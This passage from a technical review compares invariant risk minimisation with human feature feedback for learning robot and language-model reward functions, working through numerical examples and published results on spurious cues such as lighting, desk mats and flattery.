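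Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, where the digit agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time. The digit's colour agreed with the label 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training settings, but only 10 per cent in the test. Ordinary training scored 17.1 per cent on the test and IRM scored 66.9, close to the 73.0 of a network given the images without colour. The comparison favoured IRM, though, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its training options partly by test performance and did not do the same for ordinary training, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

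### Each expert as a training setting

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the penalty to rewards. It assumes that all the experts at least partly pursue the same task goal and that each also has their own preferences. In causal terms, each expert is an intervention on the process that generates trajectories.

Pooling the demonstrations labels everything any expert did as expert behaviour. If some experts contribute more trajectories than others, the states those experts favour become correlated with that label. Suppose one expert gives 40 demonstrations of carrying coffee round the left of a table, and another gives 10 of carrying it round the right. A maximum entropy learner fits the pooled data best by giving the left route ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, more reward than the right, even though both routes are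 equally good.

For maximum entropy learning, the penalty has a simple form:

D(e) = ‖average φ in expert e's demonstrations − average φ expected under the learned reward‖²

Ordinary training makes these averages match for the pooled data, while the penalty pushes them to match for each expert separately. Both experts always deliver the coffee, so a reward for delivery can match both. But no reward for going left can match both an expert who always goes left and one who never does. The network can therefore reduce the penalty only by shrinking the "left" feature, and the penalty reaches zero when the feature is gone.

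(The published objective adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, when it should subtract it. The appendix also treats the mismatch as a constant when it derives the gradient, so the update shrinks all the features together instead of singling out the ones on which experts differ.)

For larger problems, the researchers use adversarial learning. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the experts' behaviour from the robot's, and its output provides the reward. The penalty applies to the discriminator's loss on each expert.

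In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right. Three groups of simulated experts took different paths, with 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text (a figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3). Without the penalty, the learned reward overfitted the demonstrated paths. Adding the penalty made the reward account for the different paths, and a stronger penalty improved it further. In a second grid, five groups of experts moved towards a goal on the right, and only the invariant reward rose steadily in that direction. The researchers judged these rewards by looking at maps of them. They suggest that an invariant reward would also work better with new obstacles, but they report no success rates to support this.

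The second experiment used five simulated walking and running robots. For each one, the researchers learned a reward from ten demonstrations. They then changed the simulator's physics and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. These are the true rewards the policies earned after a change in body mass, when AIRL, a standard adversarial method, learned the reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
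|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty stops the reward from changing too sharply between similar inputs and does not use the division into experts. On Hopper and Half Cheetah it worked about as well as the invariance penalty, so the gain there may come from regularisation in general. The invariance penalty had a larger advantage on the other three robots, but results varied a lot between runs. The researchers also tried two other adversarial methods and three other changes, to joint range, motor range and friction. The invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of the 60 combinations.

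The experiment is weaker evidence about spurious cues than it appears from these numbers. The "experts" were copies of one trained policy with random noise added to some of its actions, so their preferences didn't differ. The researchers didn't plant a spurious cue, so the results show that the rewards transfer to new physics but not that the penalty removed a wrong feature. They also chose λ separately for each robot from the best-performing values, which requires knowing the true reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set λ.

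### If the experts want different things

The penalty discourages relying on a feature whose weight varies between people, whether the variation comes from habit or preference. Suppose two owners each give the same number of demonstrations. One takes the route away from the laptop 90 per cent of the time, and the other, who has an old laptop, takes it half the time. Fitted separately, the feature's weight would be ln 9, or 2.20, for the first owner and 0 for the second. Pooling their demonstrations gives ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which matches neither owner's preference. A strong invariance penalty pushes the weight towards zero, so the robot stops protecting the first owner's laptop even though distance from it is a causal feature of that owner's preference.

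The same thing can happen when both owners care about the laptop but by different amounts, because the constraint requires one set of weights to be best for everyone. Similarity-based learning avoids this by sharing features between people and fitting each person's weights separately. The invariant reward is reasonable for a robot that should do only what all its teachers agree on, but it leaves out the preferences particular to each teacher.

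### Recovering the unbiased part of a text

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to language-model rewards in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and ask when the variables that a reward should use are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them.

Their first theorem covers a known spurious attribute S, such as length or the presence of a phrase. Only some of the hidden variables depend on S. The theorem assumes that the text preserves all the information in the hidden variables, that S takes at least two values, and that changing S noticeably affects the variables that depend on it. Under these conditions, a model that fits the data can recover the variables that don't depend on S as a group, though possibly in scrambled form. A reward trained on that group contains no information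 about S.

Requiring independence from S can remove features that matter to people. If longer answers tend to be more complete, for example, the method discards completeness along with length. This version is also automatic only after a person has identified S.

The second theorem drops that requirement and uses several labellers instead. It assumes each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If the labellers' weights vary enough, the data determine which variables they all use. For example, if one labeller uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. Unlike IRM, it allows labellers to give a shared variable different weights.

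The shared variables are the right ones only if every labeller uses all the legitimate variables and no spurious variable influences every labeller. For example, if everybody prefers flattering answers, flattery counts as a legitimate feature, and if one labeller ignores politeness, it is excluded for everyone.

Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known attribute. On synthetic data, the recovered variables corresponded well to the true ones (an R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). In a test of flattery, they added "Yes, you are right" to answers so that it usually marked the preferred one in training, then varied this relation in the test. In another test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size in training, and the pattern weakened or reversed in the test. These are the lowest accuracies across the test conditions:

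| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With an invariance penalty (CRM, from 2025) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method was the most robust, but 0.60 is still poor for deciding whether a review is positive. Much of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the theorem. On the shoe reviews, a reward trained on all the recovered variables, including the spurious ones, already scored 0.55. Discarding the spurious ones added only 0.05, although it cut a separate measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15.

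### Too few settings for the number of cues

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear model, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training settings than spurious cues. Otherwise, some combination of those cues can look invariant.

Suppose there are two cues, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a strength, plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. The strengths are 2 and 1 in the kitchen and 1 and 2 in the study. Each cue alone fails the criterion, but their sum passes because it has a strength of 3 in both rooms, so its best weight is the same in both. If the causal feature has a strength of 1 and the same noise variance, it predicts the wrong label 16 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for the sum. IRM therefore favours the cues, and the predictor fails if their strengths become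 negative. Adding a third room with strengths of 2 and 2 would make the sum fail the criterion, because its strength there is 4. However, images and text can contain far more cues than there are settings available for training.

For non-linear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a function that uses only causal features near the training data and uses the pooled predictor everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall in the second region, but a robot that maximises a reward may well reach it.

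Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their linear theory pessimistic, because two settings were often enough in their experiments. The lamp example, with one cue and two settings, fits both views. Arjovsky's guarantee covers only linear models, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) aims to extend it to nonlinear ones. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that method as a possible improvement to their own penalty. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applied the invariance idea to data without labels.

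### When the practical penalty picks the wrong predictor

The penalty checks only whether rescaling the whole output would help, which is a weaker condition than the original constraint. Kamath and colleagues show that this can make IRM worse than ordinary training. Suppose x now agrees with the verdict 90 per cent of the time, and the lamp agrees 80 per cent of the time in one room and 75 per cent in the other. The predictor 0.625x + 0.331z has a derivative of zero in both rooms, and would however reliable the lamp was, because the terms involving the lamp's reliability cancel. It also has a lower training loss than the laptop predictor, 0.8x, so training with a strong penalty selects it.

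In a room where the lamp matches only 10 per cent of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the laptop predictor, 0.28 for the one from ordinary training and 0.38 for the one the penalty selects. Adding more rooms doesn't help if the lamp matches more than about 72 per cent of the time in all of them. The full IRM objective would select the correct predictor here, so the failure comes from the penalty used to approximate it.

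Oddly, the problem arises when the causal feature predicts the label well. It begins when the two agree more than about 85 per cent of the time with squared error, or about 92 per cent with the logistic loss, which the Bradley-Terry model uses. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits under such conditions, IRM did about as well as ordinary training rather than worse, perhaps because real training rarely finds the exact optimum.

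Sampling error causes a further difficulty. In a finite dataset, even a causal feature will disagree with the label at slightly different rates in different settings, such as 24.5 and 25.5 per cent. Differences this small can leave the zero predictor as the only one that satisfies the constraint exactly. If λ is too large, the learned predictor therefore uses no features, and if λ is too small, it still relies on the cue. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ. They also cite experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with current networks and data augmentation, matched the best specialised methods for coping with new settings.

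### Who divides the data

All these results assume that someone has already sorted the data into settings. A random split doesn't work, because both halves would contain the same correlations and every useful feature would pass. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can be worse. For example, if someone split routes by whether they were approved, staying clear of the laptop would always go with approval in one group and with rejection in the other, so even the causal feature would fail.

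It is natural to divide the data by the source of each demonstration, if someone recorded the source and the cue varies between sources. If the laptop sits at the centre of the mat in every room, both distances have the same relation to the owner's choices in every room, so both pass the invariance test. If all the demonstrations come from one owner in one kitchen, there is only one setting, and the constraint reduces to ordinary training.

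## Human feature feedback and invariance criteria compared

An invariance criterion requires comparing several training settings, so it can't be used with data from one owner in one kitchen, but the owner can say in a few seconds whether the desk mat matters. In other situations the invariance criterion has the advantage. It needs recorded training settings in which the cue's reliability varies while the causal relation stays the same. Feature feedback needs a person who can perceive the feature, name it and judge correctly whether it matters, and a robot that can find the named feature in its own measurements.

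### A cue that is equally reliable in every home

Suppose an owner approves of the half of routes that stay clear of the laptop. The laptop is thin and grey, so the robot's detector is right only 80 per cent of the time about whether a route is clear of it. In most scenes the laptop lies on a large, bright mat that the robot always detects, so staying clear of the mat agrees with staying clear of the laptop for 90 per cent of routes in every home. Let x̂ be +1 if the detector reports that a route is clear of the laptop and −1 if not, and let z be +1 if the route is clear of the mat and −1 if not. Assume that x̂ and z make independent errors in indicating whether a route is clear of the laptop.

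Training with squared error gives the predictor 0.28x̂ + 0.67z, which follows the mat feature z whenever z and x̂ disagree. Invariant risk minimisation gives the same predictor, because these weights are already optimal in every home and the penalty is therefore zero. Adding more homes of the same kind would not help.

A single feature label, the owner's statement that the mat doesn't matter, removes z. Refitting then gives 0.6x̂.

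| Predictor | Correct in the training homes | Correct where the mat is unrelated to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28x̂ + 0.67z, with or without the penalty | 90% | 50% |
| 0.6x̂, after the label | 80% | 80% |

The example works only because the detector is poor. If the robot could detect the laptop perfectly, the mat would add no information, and ordinary training with enough data would produce a reward that doesn't depend on it.

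### A cue that nobody notices

Now suppose the cue is the lighting. Owners happen to record most approved routes in the morning and most rejected ones in the afternoon, when the light is slightly warmer. Nobody notices the difference, but a network can pick it up from the pixels. The lighting agrees with approval for 95 per cent of routes in one home and 75 per cent in another, while the laptop detector is right 80 per cent of the time in both.

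Pooling equal amounts of data from the two homes gives the predictor 0.37x̂ + 0.54z, where z is now the lighting. It follows the lighting, so it is right 85 per cent of the time on average in training but 50 per cent of the time in a home without the same recording habit. The lighting fails the invariance test because its best weight when used alone is 0.9 in the first home and 0.5 in the second. The best weight for the laptop is 0.6 in both, and the laptop predictor is right 80 per cent of the time everywhere. With the practical penalty, it beats the pooled predictor once λ exceeds about 34.

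Labels do not solve this problem, because nobody thinks to ask about the lighting. Even the statement "only the laptop matters" may not be enough. If the lighting were a separate number in the raw state, a relevance mask could drop it along with everything else the owner left out, but in a camera image the lighting affects the same pixels that show the laptop.

The invariance method works here only because the owners' habits differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of invariant risk minimisation on text, creates this variation deliberately by giving each training set a different strength of spurious correlation. This is a fair test of the method, but the researchers must already know the spurious cue, so it doesn't show how often useful variation arises by itself.

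### When users disagree

Suppose six of ten owners want a robot arm to avoid their laptops, while the other four have old laptops and prefer the shorter route. If each owner counts as a training setting, a strong invariance penalty removes the laptop from the reward, which is wrong for six people. If the robot collects labels and follows the majority, it makes needless detours for the other four. If it learns a separate reward from each owner's labels, it can satisfy all ten, but it has to know which owner it is serving.

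The choice of settings can make the penalty less harmful. Ovinnikov and colleagues note that sources of demonstrations may differ in the physics of the environment, the starting positions, or the experts' preferences. Comparing several rooms for the same owner would remove cues that vary between rooms while keeping what is particular to the owner, but it requires data from several rooms for each person.

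### What a feature answer saves in theory

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) analyse how much a person can help a learner by naming features. In their protocol, the learner classifies each new example and points to an earlier one as similar. For instance, it might call a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher then gives the right class, fish, and a feature that separates the two, "lives in water".

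The learner stores these answers as a list of rules. If a rule wrongly covers a new example, the learner adds the teacher's feature to the rule as an exception. If no rule applies and the default answer is wrong, the learner starts a new rule. Suppose the examples fall into m groups, and one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The learner then needs at most m rules with at most m conditions each, and every mistake adds one condition, so it makes at most m² mistakes. With five groups the limit is 25, regardless of the number of possible features. In a small demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before its rules were all correct.

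*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme case in which each example has infinitely many yes-or-no features and one of them determines the label. A learner that receives only labels can be made to err in every round, but one that also receives feature feedback errs only once, because the teacher names the determining feature in the first correction. The saving is smaller with finitely many features. With a million features, each label can rule out half the remaining candidates, so a learner that receives only labels needs to make at most about 20 mistakes.

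The nearest result for rewards is in *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019). The learner repeatedly picks an option and observes its reward, along with noisy information about which features are relevant. Over T rounds, the total reward it loses grows like k√T, where k is the number of relevant features, compared with d√T without the extra information, where d is the total number of features. If 5 features out of 100 matter, the loss is 20 times smaller, ignoring constants. The result does not transfer directly to robots, because a robot's owner usually gives choices rather than numerical rewards.

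Wrong feature answers can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, it makes at most (k + 1)d + k when the teacher errs in k rounds. With d = 10 and k = 5, the limit rises from 10 to 65, and for some problems no method can guarantee fewer than 53. When people give only labels, their errors roughly add to d instead of multiplying it. Feature errors do less harm in some problems, such as the model with m groups. For that model, *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) gives a method that tolerates errors and whose guarantee still doesn't depend on the number of features. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) then improved the guarantee so that the limit on mistakes grows linearly, instead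 of quadratically, with the number of errors.

None of this theory protects against a teacher who consistently names the wrong feature. If an owner explains every rejection with "it passes over the mat" when the real concern is the laptop on the mat, the answers fit the protocol perfectly until the laptop is moved off the mat.

### Evidence from text classifiers

No published study appears to have compared human feature feedback with an invariance penalty on the same reward-learning task. Ovinnikov and colleagues compared their penalty only with unpenalised training and with penalties on large weights or abrupt changes in reward. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues compared different ways of using an instruction but tested no method for finding invariance across settings. The experiments with similarity queries compared human judgments with self-supervised features, but self-supervision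 is not designed to remove unstable cues. The closest evidence on what human input adds under changed conditions comes from text classification.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, changing only what was necessary. The researchers then trained classifiers on the original reviews, either alone or together with the edited versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network trained from scratch, and for BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text.

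| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original tests | Bi-LSTM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

On the edited tests, adding 1,700 edited reviews to the training data helped more than adding 17,000 originals. Part of this gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore better evidence. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, including edits raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 65.9 to 82.7 per cent and BERT's from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent. Both models also improved on Yelp reviews and on tweets.

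Edits can remove a cue's predictive value even if the editor never noticed the cue. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative. If the editors reverse every verdict but leave the word alone, the originals and edited versions together contain 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, and "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. The unnoticed lighting would likewise stop predicting whether a route is good if an owner recorded one good and one bad route under each lighting condition. This is an advantage over labels, which work only on cues that somebody names.

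Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study, which also covered a second task, cost $10,778. When two editors revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5 per cent, where identical edits would score 100. They may still have agreed about the verdict, because there are many ways to turn a positive review into a negative one.

Marking words is easier than rewriting a review. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with Feature Feedback*, describe such feedback as available "at essentially no extra cost", though the robot users who answered feature queries found them more work. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained models on film reviews to predict both the verdict and the phrases that people had marked as supporting it. For ELECTRA, another pretrained language model,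 accuracy on film reviews did not improve (93.2 without marks and 91.8 with them), but accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 79.0 to 84.6. Marks on a quarter of the training reviews gave almost the same result, 84.5. As in the mat example, the benefit appears only when the correlations change, and not always then, since BERT gained on Amazon reviews but not on Yelp reviews.

Marks did not help with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With marks, ELECTRA's score on sentence pairs from a new source fell from 86.5 to 81.9. A plausible explanation from Katakkar and colleagues is that people had marked about 80 per cent of the distinct words in the inference data at least once, compared with 21 per cent in the film reviews. In a review, "amazing" usually signals praise, but in inference a word such as "outside" can support opposite conclusions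 in different pairs. Feature feedback may therefore help most when a few features matter and they matter in the same way across examples.

A stricter method predicts the answer only from text resembling the marked phrases. It raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp to 94.7 but lowered its score on familiar inference data from 96.0 to 85.4. Setting masked-out measurements to zero carries the same risk for robots.

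### How edits can narrow what a model learns

Edits remove the correlation between the label and every feature the editor leaves unchanged, including features that cause the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors change only the verbs, the numbers stay the same while the labels flip, so a model learns to ignore the numbers.

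They analyse this in a linear model with two groups of causal features, of which people edit only one. The error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model, measured when the spurious cue no longer carries information. If the causal and spurious features are equally informative in training, the error without edits is 0.17. Edits reduce it to 0.03 when the edited group carries nine tenths of the causal signal, but increase it to 0.30 when that group carries only a quarter. An owner who produced bad demonstrations only by moving the arm over the laptop, and never by tilting the cup, could likewise teach the robot that tilt is irrelevant.

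Their experiments on inference showed the same effect. They compared two models, each trained on 1,400 examples. The model trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3 per cent on new examples of that kind, and the model trained without edits scored 74.9. On examples whose answer depends on a negation, the model trained on edits scored lower, at 55.0 compared with 69.3. Including more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on text from other sources. But edits improved accuracy on such text only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, and the benefit was smaller for stronger models. BERT scored 60.2 with edits and 59.7 without them, while RoBERTa, which had learned from more text, scored 70.0 with edits and 73.8 without.

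The editors also often turned a true sentence into a false one by adding "not", which strengthened an existing correlation between negation and contradiction. On examples where this correlation is misleading, accuracy was 49.6 per cent with edits and 57.5 without. Joshi and He also cite one study that found no benefit from edits on inference, and another that found edits help with question answering only if they are much cheaper to produce than new examples. A third study reported that the two cost about the same.

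These results show that human input is incomplete in systematic ways, and that a learner that treats it as complete can perform worse than one that never received it. They do not favour automatic invariance, because none of the experiments tested it.

### Naming the invariance and enforcing it

Several methods combine the two approaches. A person, or a language model acting on a person's words, names what should not affect the reward, and training enforces it. A simple version of the objective is

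L = L_fit + λ·E|R(s′) − R(s)|

where L_fit measures how badly the reward fits the demonstrations or comparisons, and s′ is a copy of s in which only the named feature has changed. In the mat example, flipping z changes the output of 0.28x̂ + 0.67z by 1.33 and leaves 0.6x̂ unchanged. The penalty therefore separates the two predictors even with data from a single home, because the changed copies supply the variation that the homes lack.

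The masking loss in *Masked IRL* has this form and takes the names from an instruction. ReCouPLe, from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, takes the name from a stated reason. Most of its improvement came from enforcing the invariance rather than from the reason alone. The copied demonstrations in the mug experiments enforce the invariance through data instead of a penalty.

These designs also handle disagreement between people better. In *Masked IRL*, the set of ignored measurements depends on the instruction, so one network can reward protecting the laptop for one owner and ignore the laptop for another.

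It is hard to change the named feature and nothing else. Srivastava and colleagues point out that altering a spurious attribute of a text can alter a causal one too. They tried several kinds of ties, which are pairs of answers labeled equally good, including an answer and its paraphrase. The most robust reward models came from combining deliberately improved and worsened answers with ties between two answers paired with an unrelated question. Making these ties requires no editing of the answers.

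A robot could also use both kinds of evidence, one after the other. The owner's label would remove the mat, and a penalty across homes would then remove the lighting. If the laptop's best weight is high for one owner and near zero for another, the robot could also ask both owners whether the laptop matters before discarding it. None of the reward-learning studies described here tested such a sequence.

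### Costs and failures

| Method | Main cost | Typical error | What happens if its assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature label or reason | Seconds to answer, plus work to connect the words to measurements | Leaves in a cue that nobody mentioned | If the person misjudges a causal feature, the robot ignores something that matters |
| Edited examples | About five minutes per film review | Makes unedited causal features look irrelevant | If the edits cover too few causal features, the result can be worse than with no edits |
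| Invariance penalty | Data from several recorded sources, and a search for λ | Leaves in a cue that is equally reliable everywhere | If preferences vary between sources, the robot drops a causal feature |
| Named invariance | An instruction or reason, plus altered copies or constraints in training | Applies a wrong name consistently | If changing the named feature also changes a causal one, the reward learns to ignore both |

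Accuracy on familiar data is a poor way to catch these errors, because a wrong label can produce higher accuracy than a correct one. In the mat example, the owner's correct label lowers accuracy in the training homes from 90 to 80 per cent. If the owner had wrongly dismissed the laptop, the robot would have relied on the mat alone and its accuracy there would have stayed at 90 per cent.
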